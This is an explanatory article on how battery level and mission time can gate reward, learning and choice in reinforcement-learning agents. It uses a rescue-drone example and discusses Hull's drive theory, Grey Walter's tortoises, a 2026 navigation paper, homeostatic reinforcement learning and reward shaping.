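# Motivational Gating: How Battery Level and Mission Time Can Shape Learning, Choice and Goals in Autonomous Agents

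## Internal states and learning from reward

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal that people have set. Most of the information it acts on describes its surroundings, such as walls, wind and the position of a target. It also acts on internal state variables, which are quantities that describe the agent itself, such as the charge left in its battery or the time it has spent on its mission. One line of work in robotics draws on the psychology of hunger and thirst to decide how an agent should use these variables.

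A drone might be photographing flooded streets for a rescue service with 30% of its battery left and 80% of its mission time used (40 of 50 minutes). What should its battery level and elapsed time affect?

How a drone should respond to its battery level depends partly on where it is, since a 30% charge is ample if the dock is around the corner but too little if the dock is across town. Battery level and mission time can also conflict, because having little time left favours flying fast and a low battery favours saving energy. The designer must also decide whether these readings should change only how the drone flies for the next ten minutes, or also its estimates of which streets are worth visiting. Changes to the estimates are harder to see from the ground and may persist after the battery is full and the drone is flying normally again.

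### The terms of reward learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, receiving a numerical score after each step. Suppose the drone divides the flooded district into a 20-by-20 grid.

The *state* is the agent's description of its situation when it chooses. Here it is just the cell the drone is in:

s = (x, y)

The *action* is what the agent does next, from a fixed menu:

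a ∈ {up, down, left, right, hover}

The *reward* is the number that follows, and the designer writes the rule for it. This drone receives 10 when its action yields a photograph of a stranded person, and −1 otherwise:

r = R(s, a)

A rule that gives each action a probability in each state is the agent's *policy*.

An agent that counted only the next reward would never cross three empty streets to reach a crowded one. So it counts later rewards too, at a declining weight. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the decline:

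G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 0.98, a reward fifty moves further away keeps about 36% of its weight, compared with about 0.5% when γ is 0.9.

The *value* of a state is the average of G over everything that might happen if the agent starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action is the same average with the first action fixed:

V(s) = E(G | s)  and  Q(s, a) = E(G | s, a)

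At the start the agent does not know these values. It keeps a table of guesses, one for each pair of state and action, and corrects one entry after every move. The correction begins with the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the value the agent predicted and the reward plus next value it then found:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ is the new cell, and "max" picks out the best-rated action there. The *learning rate* α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap the agent closes:

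new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + αδ

Suppose the table rates moving right from the drone's current cell at 5. The drone moves right, finds nobody and receives −1, and the best action in the new cell is rated 8. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 1.2, so the rating rises to 5 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 5.12. The rating rises despite the penalty because the move led to a better cell than the old rating implied. Over many flights, these updates raise the ratings of moves that lead towards a crowded street, beginning in the cells nearest to it and spreading cell by cell to those farther away.

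That leaves the choosing. An agent that always took its top-rated action would rarely find out that one of its low ratings was wrong. *Softmax* choice gives every action some chance, and a better one for a higher rating:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/κ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/κ)

The sum runs over all the available actions b, and κ is the *temperature*. Suppose the drone can move only right, away from the dock, with a rating of 5.12, or left, towards the dock, with a rating of 4.12. At a temperature of 1, it goes right 73% of the time. This rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.25 and falls to 56% at a temperature of 4.

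### Five ways in for the battery reading

These formulas have no term for charge or time, so a drone using this table looks up the same ratings at 30% charge as on a full battery. To make the agent respond to its condition, designers often combine the readings into a motivational signal, a single number M that grows as that condition worsens. For a drone with 30% charge and 80% of its time elapsed, averaging missing charge and elapsed time gives M = (0.7 + 0.8)/2 = 0.75. A motivational gate is the part of the agent that uses M to alter reward, learning or choice.

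The readings can also be used without a gate, **as an input to the policy**. The designer adds charge b and elapsed time τ to the state, which becomes (x, y, b, τ), and the drone then keeps separate ratings for the same street at different levels of charge. The reward rule can stay the same if it already penalises a drone that runs flat far from its dock, because the drone can learn from experience how charge matters. Ratings that change with the internal state and return when that state returns are called state-dependent values. Adding the readings makes the table much larger. With 400 cells and five actions it has 2,000 entries, but ten levels each of charge and time increase that to 200,000, and the drone has to try every one. A neural network in place of the table needs only two more inputs, but it still needs flights at many levels of charge to learn their effect.

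Another reason to include time in the state has little to do with need. The sum G has no end date, so it doesn't reflect when the mission ends. If the drone makes two moves a minute, it has 20 moves left and can't reach a crowded street 30 moves away, so that street is worth nothing to this mission. A table that leaves out time would still give the street the same value as at take-off.

A gate can instead make need **part of the reward**. Suppose it subtracts twice the motivational signal, so that the −1 for an empty street becomes −2.5. The same move to the right then gives an error of −2.5 + 7.2 − 5 = −0.3, and its rating falls to 4.97 instead of rising to 5.12. If the state includes charge, the lower rating applies only at low charge. If the state is only the cell, the same rating applies at every level of charge, so the drone uses the lower rating on its next flight with a full battery,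 until later updates correct it. The designer also specifies the agent's goal through the reward. With the penalty, that goal becomes a mixture of finding people and staying out of need, and the factor of two sets their relative weight.

Need can also **control how much the agent learns**. If the gate multiplies the learning rate by 1 + 2M, raising it from 0.1 to 0.25, the original update lifts the rating from 5 to 5.30. Over many flights, varying the rate with need can skew the estimate. For example, a street might earn the drone 6 on average when it arrives low on charge, because it then flies slowly and spots more people, and 2 when it arrives fully charged. If half the visits are of each kind and the learning rate never changes, an estimate of the immediate reward settles around 4. With the same street and reward rule, but a rate of 0.25 on low charge and 0.1 on full, the estimate settles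 around (0.25 × 6 + 0.1 × 2)/0.35, or about 4.9, because low-charge visits carry more weight.

**As a control on choice**, need changes neither the reward nor the table, and acts only when the drone picks a move. If the gate divides the temperature by 1 + M, the temperature falls from 1 to 0.57, and the drone goes right 85% of the time instead of 73%. At the start of the next mission, with a full battery and a fresh clock, M is zero and the original odds return. However, a lower temperature favours the top-rated move, which here leads away from the dock, so a drone at 30% battery becomes more likely to fly outwards. A gate that adds 2 to the score of the homeward move works better, because left then scores 6.12 against 5.12 and the drone heads home 73% of the time. Need can still have lasting effects indirectly, because the drone's moves determine which streets it can learn about. Need can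 also act through reward and temperature together, as in the navigation system that Shan, Guidi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, which computes its signal from battery level and mission time.

Finally, the reading can work **as a hard limit from outside the learner**. A separate program checks each move in advance and blocks any that would leave too little charge for the flight home plus a reserve. Say the drone has 30% charge and is 19 cells from the dock, each move uses 1%, and the reserve is 10%. Moving right would leave it with 29% and put it 20 cells from the dock, where it would need 30%. The program therefore blocks the move and sends the drone home, however highly the table rates going on. A headwind that doubles the charge used per cell can still leave the drone without enough to get back. And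 if the table records the flight home as the result of the blocked move, the drone learns a false value for that move.

### Hull's drives and Grey Walter's tortoises

In 1943, well before these update rules existed, the American psychologist Clark Hull proposed a drive theory of behaviour. A bodily need for something such as food or water produces a drive, which is a state of tension, and an action that reduces the drive becomes more likely in the same situation later. As with a thermostat, there is a set point, the level at which the body should keep some variable, and the drive measures how far the present level is from it. Hull treated the strength of a response as habit multiplied by drive, where habit comes from training and drive from the present need. A well-trained rat that has just eaten therefore does not hurry through a maze, because its habit is strong but its drive is low.

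Need therefore plays two roles in Hull's theory, because a fall in drive acts as a reward and the current drive governs choice. Later researchers turned the first idea into an exact reward formula. The theory had difficulty explaining behaviour that relieves no obvious need, such as when people who are fed, rested and safe still spend energy on a trip to the fairground.

By the end of 1949, William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol, was showing the press two small wheeled machines, Elmer and Elsie, that he called tortoises. Each had a photocell, a touch switch and a two-valve amplifier. *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (Walter, 1953), which takes its title from the machines' mock-Latin name, describes how they responded to light. In the dark, the steering motor kept rotating the photocell. Moderate light stopped the rotation, and the machine drove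 ahead at full speed. Bright light restarted the steering motor at half speed, so the machine swerved away.

Battery level affected the behaviour of Walter's robot tortoises through a quirk of the circuit. According to *The first biologically inspired robots* (Holland, 2003), the amplifiers lost gain as the batteries ran down, so a lamp bright enough to repel a freshly charged tortoise no longer repelled a run-down one. Walter put a 20-watt lamp and a charger inside a hutch. A charged tortoise would keep out, but a run-down one would drive in towards the lamp. The charger would hold it until the battery was full, and then the lamp would repel it again. The weakening supply changed the tortoise's response directly, without a battery gauge or a computed motivational signal.

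Holland found no record of the whole cycle ever running with complete success. Walter wrote that, on their own, "a majority of the creatures would perish by the wayside". The lamp eventually set fire to the hutch, and the replacement hutch had a lamp but never a charger. The cause of the effect is also uncertain. The website *Grey Walter's Tortoises* (2015) reprints a 1951 article by K. H. Fletcher, who attributed the effect to a battery too weak to turn the steering motor. The same site reports that neither a restored tortoise nor the modern replicas have shown the effect, and suggests that finer adjustment might bring it out. The tortoises are good evidence that someone had the idea by 1950, but not that it kept a machine running.

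Elmer and Elsie could not learn from experience, so a low battery could change how they responded to a lamp but could not leave them with a new preference once they had recharged. Need can, by contrast, make a lasting change to the drone's table, though that change is not necessarily a new goal. A drone that has given one street a lower value is still looking for stranded people. If it came to look for charging docks instead, that would be goal drift, a lasting shift in the goal an agent acts on, away from the one its designers gave it. An internal state can affect the drone in five ways. Which of them change only its behaviour, and which can change its goal?

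## A gate driven by battery level and mission time

In the navigation system that Shan and colleagues published in March 2026, need affects an agent in two of the five ways at once. As the agent's battery drains and its mission goes on, the same move earns less reward and the agent picks its top-rated action more often.

The task resembles the flood drone's, with the same five actions but without a dock. Four simulated agents search a floor plan for a fixed target that sends out radio beacons. The mission succeeds once the agents' combined measurements are good enough, in theory, to place the target to within half a metre. Doorways on the way may give an agent a clear radio path to the target. Shan and colleagues call these doorways "gates", but they are unrelated to the motivational gate. Satellite positioning fails in some patches of the floor plan, which makes an agent's estimate of its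 own location uncertain there.

Each agent keeps a table of ratings for its moves and corrects it by temporal-difference error, just as the drone does. It keeps a second table for planning, which it updates by replaying remembered moves, and it blends the two tables according to how well each method has been predicting. A *Pavlovian* component learns a value for each place, regardless of what the agent does there. The agent uses that value to raise the score of moves into doorways and lower the score of moves into the patches without positioning.

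### From two readings to one number

With b as the fraction of charge left and τ as the fraction of mission time used, the motivational signal is:

M = 0.4(1 − b) + 0.4τ

It is 0 when the battery is full and no mission time has been used, and it cannot exceed 0.8. For the flood drone, with 30% of its charge left and 80% of its time used, it is 0.28 + 0.32 = 0.60.

The agent subtracts 0.6M from each reward before it computes the error:

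δ = (r − 0.6M) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

At M = 0.60 the deduction is 0.36. The Pavlovian component makes the same deduction in its own error. Separately, the gate divides the temperature by 1 + M:

κ = κ₀/(1 + M)

The base temperature κ₀ starts at 1.2 and falls during training. At the start of training, the drone's need would lower the temperature to 0.75. With two actions to choose from, one scoring a point higher than the other, the drone would then pick the higher-scoring action 79% of the time instead of 70%.

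For a drone at M = 0.60 crossing an empty room, the deduction of 0.36 at every step is nearly all of the reward. The only other reward for an ordinary move depends on the strength of the beacon, as a fraction of its strength one metre from the target. In the open that fraction is about 0.01 at ten metres, and it is far smaller behind a wall. The larger rewards and penalties apply only occasionally. An agent earns 100 when the mission succeeds and 8 for entering a doorway, and it loses 8 for entering a patch without positioning and 1.2 for a collision.

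Even so, need plays a smaller part here than in interoceptive reinforcement learning, which *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes as using the agent's internal state as a primary reward signal. Shan and colleagues instead start with a reward for finding the target and subtract from it.

Adding the two readings hides which need is pressing. M would also be 0.60 for a drone whose battery is dead halfway through the mission. The formula is linear, so a fall in charge from 95% to 90% raises M as much as a fall from 5% to 0%. Shan and colleagues chose the weights empirically and give no theoretical reason for weighting the two readings equally.

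### A charge for every step

Shan and colleagues write that the signal "penalizes inefficient actions", but the equations do this only indirectly. The gate computes M from the readings before the current action uses any energy, so at a given moment the deduction is the same whether the drone flies or hovers.

Hovering uses less energy than moving, which slightly reduces later deductions. If a move uses 1% of the battery and hovering uses half that, one step of hovering keeps M lower by 0.002 from then on. This reduces the deduction by 0.0012 per step, or at most 0.06 in total with the paper's discount factor of 0.98. But hovering also delays success by a step. If success is 30 steps away, the delay lowers the discounted return by about 1.1, nearly twenty times the amount saved. The agent's table doesn't attribute even that small saving to hovering, because it doesn't record the remaining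 charge.

The deduction does discourage long missions. The paper's parameter list gives no battery capacity or energy cost per move, so this example assumes that the battery and the clock both run out at step 800, the longest mission the simulation allows. M then rises by 0.001 per step, and the deductions, before discounting, add up as follows.

| Steps in the mission | M at the end | Deduction on the last step | Total deducted |
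|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 48 |
| 800 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 192 |

Doubling a mission's length roughly quadruples the total penalty, since the agent is penalized for twice as many steps and the average penalty per step is twice as large. Trained agents finished in 31 steps, so they incurred almost no penalty. The penalty for a mission that runs to the limit is nearly twice the reward for success.

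Discounting already favours short missions, however. A reward of 100 is worth about 83 to an agent 10 steps away from earning it and about 56 to one 30 steps away, a gap of about 28 before rounding. A steady deduction of 0.36 per step takes 3.3 off the short route and 8.2 off the long one, which widens the gap only to 33, so most of the pressure to be quick comes from discounting rather than the gate. A rising time penalty can also make it better to end a mission without succeeding, but these agents have no action for giving up.

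### Ratings that leave out the battery

Need changes the reward, but the agent's state includes only its position, so its tables have no entry for charge or time. Each rating therefore combines updates from visits at every level of need, and is not a state-dependent value that changes with need. If half the visits to a cell come at M = 0.1 and half at M = 0.6, the deductions are 0.06 and 0.36, and the rating settles as if every deduction were 0.21. That is too large a deduction for a freshly charged agent and too small for a run-down one.

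The averaging does harm mainly when it lowers some ratings in a cell more than others, because softmax responds only to differences between scores. This can happen when an agent tries different actions at different times. Suppose two moves from a cell are equally good, but the agent has mostly tried going right early in its missions, at M = 0.1, and going up late in them, at M = 0.6. Deductions then lower the rating for going up by an extra 0.30. At a temperature of 1.2, an agent with only those two moves would go right 56% of the time. At 0.03, the base temperature by the end of training, the agent would go right practically every time.

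Further visits can correct this, but more slowly as training goes on, because the learning rate falls from 0.55 to 0.09. Removing more than half of an outdated deduction takes one visit at the higher rate and about eight at the lower.

Replaying old moves may add to the problem. After each real step, the agent replays two moves from earlier in the mission and corrects its planning table with the same error formula. Read literally, the formula penalizes those old moves according to the agent's current need. A move made on a nearly full battery would get a penalty of 0.36 if replayed at M = 0.60.

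Need also affects how the agent blends the two tables, an effect Shan and colleagues don't discuss. The agent gives the first table more weight when that table's errors mostly stay close to zero. But the table records only position, so it can't predict a deduction that depends on charge. The error shifts by 0.30 between a visit at M = 0.1 and one at M = 0.6, even if nothing else has changed. If that is more than the formula's tolerance, it counts as a bad prediction, and the agent relies more on planning. The list of parameters gives no figure for the tolerance, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

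The Pavlovian pull depends on need in an odder way, because its strength is the absolute size of the place's value. A neighbouring doorway attracts the agent less if deductions lower that value from 4 to 3, but more if they lower it from −3 to −4. It's hard to see why a designer would want this, and it may be an accident of the formula.

Adding charge and time to the state would fix most of these faults but, as with the flood drone, would create a much larger table to fill. The grid has 24 by 36 cells, so the table needs 4,320 entries for five actions. An agent that used all 800 steps in each of its 1,200 training missions would make 960,000 moves, or about 220 per entry. With ten levels each of charge and time, there would be 432,000 entries and only about two moves for each. Three levels of each would leave about 25 moves per entry, which might be workable in a simulation this small. Shan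 and colleagues plan to move to neural networks, which would avoid the larger table.

Two months earlier, some of the same researchers had described a gate with a wider role in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (Guidi, Shan and colleagues, 2026). They write that it "modulates learning sensitivity" and balances external against internal reward, but they give no equation for it. In the March equations, M does not affect the learning rate, which falls on a fixed schedule. The deduction changes the error that the agent learns from, but not the fraction of that error it absorbs.

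### A misplaced temperature

Taken exactly as printed, the March paper's rule for choosing actions would disable the temperature part of the gate. Softmax divides each score by the temperature and then takes the exponential. The printed formula takes the exponential first:

P(a | s) = [exp(score of a)/κ] / Σ [exp(score of b)/κ]

Every term now contains the factor 1/κ, which cancels. For scores of 1 and 0, the formula gives the better action a 73% probability at temperatures of both 1.2 and 0.75, the same as ordinary softmax at a temperature of 1.

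This is probably a misplaced bracket. Shan and colleagues call the rule conventional, and they attribute the aimless movement of untrained agents to a high temperature, which would make no sense if temperature had no effect. Their pseudocode also cites the wrong equation for softmax, so this would not be the only slip in the manuscript.

The results suggest that the simulation used the ordinary rule. If we count only the reward for success, an agent 20 steps from success with the temperature stuck at 1 would waste about one move in six, even where two directions led equally well to the target. It would be unlikely to take the direct 31-step routes that the paper reports. If the code did match the printed formula, the gate must have worked entirely through reward.

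### Faster learning, same final routes

Shan and colleagues compared four kinds of agent, each with and without the motivational signal. The simplest had only the ordinary table, and the others added the Pavlovian component, planning, or both. The agents trained for 1,200 missions on one floor plan with the target always in the same place. The learning curves average 40 simulation runs.

All four kinds of agent learned faster with the signal, needing fewer steps to locate the target at the same point in training. The benefit was clearest for the two kinds without planning. Agents with both additions learned fastest, settling after around 200 missions, and the signal still improved on that. The paper shows these differences as curves and doesn't give the number of missions the signal saved.

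Shan and colleagues plotted the routes, for a single random seed, of agents that had the Pavlovian component but no planning. In their first mission, all the agents wandered, with or without the signal. By mission 100, those with the signal were heading for the target's part of the building, while the others still roamed widely. By mission 1,200, both groups flew directly to the target without collisions.

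This is roughly what one would expect from the size of the deduction. Untrained agents can stay out for hundreds of steps, so M has time to grow. Once they learn to finish in 31 steps, M reaches only about 0.03 if the battery and clock last 800 steps, and the gate lowers the temperature by 3%. The trained agents would have had almost no experience of a condition like the flood drone's. Shan and colleagues do not report testing a trained agent with a low battery.

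The faster learning may not depend on the battery reading. If the table starts at zero, as is common, a penalty on every step makes moves the agent has tried look worse than untried ones, which pushes it into new parts of the building. Without that penalty, an ordinary move earns a tiny positive reward for signal strength, so familiar areas look slightly better than unknown ones. A fixed penalty of 0.2 per step would have much the same effect and wouldn't require a battery gauge.

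At M = 0.60, the signal divides the temperature by 1.6. If the base temperature falls by 0.4% after each mission, as the paper's figures imply, this has the same effect as about 117 further missions of scheduled cooling. The agent then explores as little as an agent without the signal would that many missions later. A designer could get a comparable reduction by cooling faster from the start.

Shan and colleagues didn't compare their gate with a fixed deduction and a faster cooling schedule, so the experiment can't show whether the readings themselves help. They also didn't test the deduction and the temperature change separately, or vary the weights on battery level, time and the deduction. The experiment supports only the claim that the gate as a whole speeds up training on one simulated floor plan. Shan and colleagues also describe the resulting navigation as more resource-efficient, but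 they report the number of steps and no separate measure of energy. They leave trials on physical robots for future work.

The companion study by Guidi and colleagues doesn't fill these gaps. They used a grid of the same size and ran 60 simulations of 2,400 missions each, with rewards of plus and minus 5 for the two kinds of place and a penalty of 2 for collisions. They found that the Pavlovian component and planning both improved learning, but none of their four conditions tested the gate. Their reward rule also deducts 2 whenever an agent has no clear radio path to the target, which is similar to a flat penalty, but they didn't test that deduction separately.

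Battery level may have been a side issue for Guidi and colleagues, who acknowledge funding from CUE-GO, a European Research Council project. *Environmental radio cues for autonomous agent decision-making*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of funded research, lists aims that concern radio cues, navigation and cooperation between agents but don't mention energy or mission time.

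Shan and colleagues also compare their result to the psychologist Edward Tolman's work on rats, which they describe as exploring a maze diffusely without hunger and heading for the goal once they had a motive. The comparison is loose. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Tolman showed that rats built maps that helped them learn the way to a reward more quickly, so unrewarded wandering can be useful. The simulated agents never had an unrewarded period, since they could earn rewards from their first mission, and Shan and colleagues didn't switch the signal on partway through to see whether earlier exploration had helped.

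The biological analogy also fails because the signal in the simulation can't weaken during a mission. Shan and colleagues describe the gate as a feedback loop in which the agent adjusts its behaviour and the signal then weakens, much as hunger fades after a meal. But their floor plan has no charger and the clock only runs forward, so an agent can at most slow the rise in M by hovering. The agents therefore never have to decide, as the flood drone does, whether to carry on or turn back to the dock. Even with a charger, the reward rule would give no reward for reaching it, and the agent would gain only from smaller deductions on later steps.

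## Reward defined as the reduction of a need

Clark Hull's theory suggests a different rule, in which recharging is itself rewarding because it reduces a need. Keramati and Gutkin made this idea precise in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and compared its predictions with animal experiments in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). The approach is called homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps variables such as its temperature and blood sugar nearly constant.

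### From deficit to reward

Let H be the list of an agent's internal state variables and H* the list of their set points. For a drone that monitors its charge and the heat of its motors, let u be the gap between its charge and the set point, and w the gap for motor heat. The drive combines the gaps into one number:

D(H) = (uⁿ + wⁿ)^(1/m)

Further variables add further terms inside the bracket. An action has some effect K on the internal state, such as ten points of charge, and the reward is the fall in drive that follows:

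r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The exponents n and m control the shape of the drive. n must be larger than m for a needier agent to value relief more, and m must be larger than 1 for one need to dampen interest in another. The 2014 paper states this correctly, but the 2011 paper reverses the inequality between n and m. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) swaps the two letters and has a stray symbol in the formula.

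Suppose n is 4, m is 2 and the motors are at their set point. The drive is then the square of the charge deficit, u². Let the set point for charge be 80%, since a battery wears faster if it is always full. At 20% charge the deficit is 60, so gaining ten points of charge gives a reward of 60² − 50² = 1,100. At 60% charge the deficit is 20, and the same gain gives a reward of 300. At 80% the reward is −100, because the gain takes the drone past its set point.

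Since the reward now depends on charge, the agent's state has to include charge too, which again makes the table much larger. Keramati and Gutkin describe a shortcut, meant as a model of habits in animals, in which the agent keeps the ratings it learned in one internal state and multiplies them all by the ratio of the new drive to the old. This scaling is crude. If the drone's deficit grows from 20 to 60, the drive grows ninefold, but the reward for ten points of charge less than quadruples. The scaling also raises every positive rating, including those of actions that have nothing to do with charging.

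### What the shape of the drive implies

If c is the charge gained, and charge is the only need, the reward becomes:

r = u² − (u − c)² = 2cu − c²

The first term contains the effect of deprivation, because each extra point of deficit adds 20 to the value of a ten-point recharge. Animals show a similar pattern. In some experiments, a rat must press a lever more times for each new food pellet than for the last, and Keramati and Gutkin cite evidence that hungrier rats keep pressing longer before giving up.

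The second term lowers the reward for large recharges. The reward is greatest when the recharge exactly fills the deficit, and it turns negative when the recharge is more than twice the deficit. Several earlier models multiplied the size of an outcome by the level of deprivation, so in those models a bigger meal is always better. Keramati and Gutkin propose using this difference to test between the theories.

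The same term also makes the agent averse to risk. For example, one dock might always supply 10 points of charge, while another supplies 20 points half the time and nothing otherwise. At a deficit of 20, the reliable dock gives a reward of 300, while the other gives either 400 or 0, an average of 200. The difference of 100 equals the variance of the second dock's supply and is the same at any deficit. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent learned to prefer the steadier of two compartments that supplied the same average amount of energy. Losses also count for more than equal gains. At a deficit of 20, losing 10 points gives a reward of -500, while gaining 10 gives 300.

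An unrelated need matters only if m is greater than 1. In a plain sum of squares, u² + w², the motor term is the same before and after a recharge, so it cancels. With n = 4 and m = 2 it does not. Suppose the charge deficit is 20 and the motors are 40 degrees too hot, with a degree counting the same as a point of charge. Ten points of charge then earn:

√(20⁴ + 40⁴) − √(10⁴ + 40⁴) ≈ 46

With cool motors they earn 300. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in animals, such as thirst weakening learned responses for food.

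It's less clear that a robot needs this feature. The plain sum of squares already favors the larger problem, because cooling the motors by ten degrees earns 700 and adding ten points of charge earns 300. Taking the root makes the preference much stronger, with rewards of about 664 and 46. That might suit a drone whose motors are about to fail, but it also gives a drone with hot motors little reason to use a dock it is passing.

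### Why seeking reward keeps the drive low

Keramati and Gutkin's central result is that an agent which maximises this reward also stays as close to its set point as it can over time. The proof needs only some regrouping. Let D₀ be the drive at the start, D₁ the drive one step later, and so on. The first reward is D₀ − D₁, the next is D₁ − D₂, and the discounted sum is:

G = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

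Every drive after D₀ appears twice, at the end of one step and at the start of the next. The two appearances of D₁ are −D₁ and +γD₁, which add up to −(1 − γ)D₁. Those of D₂ are −γD₂ and +γ²D₂, which add up to −(1 − γ)γD₂. Collecting all the terms gives:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive whenever the discount factor is below 1, so the policy with the highest G is the one with the lowest discounted total of future drive. This relationship holds for every path the agent might take, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random.

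A drone with a deficit of 20 could either recharge now, in two steps, or keep flying and later swap its battery for one charged to the set point.

| Plan | Deficit at each step | Rewards | G at γ = 0.9 | G at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge now | 20, 10, 0 | 300, 100 | 390 | 400 |
| Fly on first | 20, 30, 0 | −500, 900 | 310 | 400 |

The formula gives the same totals. Recharging now yields 400 − 0.1 × 100 = 390, and flying on first yields 400 − 0.1 × 900 = 310.

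Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate drives cancel and G is the first drive minus the last. A drone that let its charge fall to 1% before swapping the battery would also score 400, because the later gain offsets the earlier loss. With a discount factor just below 1, the better plan still scores higher, but the difference is harder to learn. At γ = 0.98 the two plans score 398 and 382, so the gap shrinks from 80 to 16.

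Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this may explain why animals discount the future at all. Their argument depends on defining reward as the fall in drive. If an agent instead lost D points at every step, it would have a reason to stay near its set point even without discounting, at least over a fixed number of steps.

The two rules also differ when a mission can end early. Suppose a drone has landed on a roof with a deficit of 60, out of reach of any dock, and γ is 0.9. If it loses D points at every step, the penalty for staying there is 3,600 a step, or 36,000 in total after discounting. Running its battery flat brings a single penalty of 6,400 and ends the mission, so the drone does better by running flat. With drive reduction, staying scores higher, because it earns nothing while running flat earns 3,600 − 6,400 = −2,800. An early end then counts as if the drive had stayed at its last level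 forever. Keramati and Gutkin avoid the problem in their 2014 proof by considering only paths that finish at the set point.

The theory also explains how an animal can act before it has any need, which Hull's theory could not. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature grew smaller. On the ninth day the rats received only the cue, and their temperature rose above normal, which suggests that they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Simulated agents with the drive-reduction reward learned to do the same.

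A drone could prepare for a headwind in a similar way. If it waits at its set point of 80% and then flies a leg that uses 20 points, it ends 20 points below the set point, with a drive of 400. If it first charges to 90%, it is 10 points above the set point before the leg and 10 points below it afterwards, with a drive of 100 each time. If the drone then returns to 80% in both cases, the total discounted reward at γ = 0.9 is −19 for charging first and −36 for waiting. At γ = 1, both totals are zero.

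These results describe the best policy, but an agent could still destroy itself while learning it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that began 30 units from the set point with no prior knowledge and moved one unit up or down at each step. Such an agent soon learns that moving further away is punishing, so it tends to turn back before going far. Among 100,000 agents over 1,500 steps, the largest deviation from the set point was 61 units. If one unit were 1% of charge, a drone that fell that far below a set point of 80% would still have 19% left. But the simulated agents could reverse direction at any step, while a drone in the air can't recharge until it reaches a dock.

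### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Suppose the flood drone already has a reward for finding people, and its designer wants to add something about charge without altering the best way to search. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions are safe. Their method, *potential-based reward shaping*, gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

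F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole path, each potential after the first is added at one step and subtracted at the next with the same discount, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. Every policy starts in the same state, so every policy's score changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other kind of added term is guaranteed to preserve the best policy in every task. If missions end, the potential must be zero at the end, or the leftover term can favour one ending over another.

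Drive reduction is very close to this form. If the potential is minus the drive, the shaping term is D(s) − γD(s′). The drive-reduction reward has no γ in it, and the difference can be written out:

D(s) − D(s′) = [D(s) − γD(s′)] − (1 − γ)D(s′)

The shaping term in square brackets does not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is a small penalty on the level of need, which makes the agent favor states near its set point. When the deficit falls from 20 to 10 at γ = 0.9, the shaping term is 310 and the penalty is 10, so the reward is 300.

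A penalty on the level of need changes the best policy because nothing later cancels it. Shan and colleagues, for example, deduct 0.6M at every step. Suppose a detour earns 1 point but leaves M higher by 0.05 for the rest of a long mission. The extra deduction is 0.03 a step, which at γ = 0.98 adds up to nearly 1.5, so the detour is no longer worthwhile. If the designer instead used −0.6M as a potential, the agent would lose about 0.029 when M rose and regain 0.0006 at each later step. After discounting, these gains equal the loss, so the detour is worth 1 point again.

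The choice therefore depends on why the designer cares about charge. If charge matters only because a drone with a flat battery can't find people, a shaping term can speed up learning and leave the mission as the only goal. If the battery itself needs protecting, the level penalty is the better choice, though it will sometimes make the drone miss a photograph. The theorem assumes that the agent's state includes whatever the potential depends on. With a table that records only position, a shaping term based on charge would distort the ratings in much the same way as Shan and colleagues' deduction. The theorem also applies only to the best policy, so a half-trained drone may still behave differently with the shaping term than without it.

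### Simulated bodies and real robots

In the original theory, the internal state changes only when the agent acts, so an agent that reached its set point could stay there indefinitely by doing nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent whose body changes even when the agent is idle. It also replaces separate steps with continuous time, so discounting depends on how long an action takes, not just on how many actions come before the reward.

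The reward becomes the rate at which the drive is falling, and the equivalence survives in this form:

V = D + ln(γ) · J

J is the discounted total of future drive. Because γ is below 1, ln(γ) is negative, so a policy that maximises V again minimises J. At γ = 0.98, the multiplier ln(γ) is −0.0202, almost the same as the −0.02 in the step-by-step version.

Laurencon and colleagues tested this in a simulated two-dimensional world with several resources at fixed places. The agent could walk, run, turn, eat and sleep. Its muscles tired as it moved, and it grew sleepy if it went too long without rest. Past certain thresholds it could no longer run, then no longer walk, and extreme sleepiness forced it to sleep. It had the drive function from the start but had to learn how its body worked and where the resources were. One neural network predicted how each action would change its body and surroundings,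 and another estimated J.

After training, the second network estimated lower future drive near whichever resource the agent lacked, so the agent had learned to connect needs with places. Laurencon and colleagues say that it learned to find and identify resources, but they report no survival times and no comparison with another reward. They describe the work as a proof of concept, and the simulated world had no randomness.

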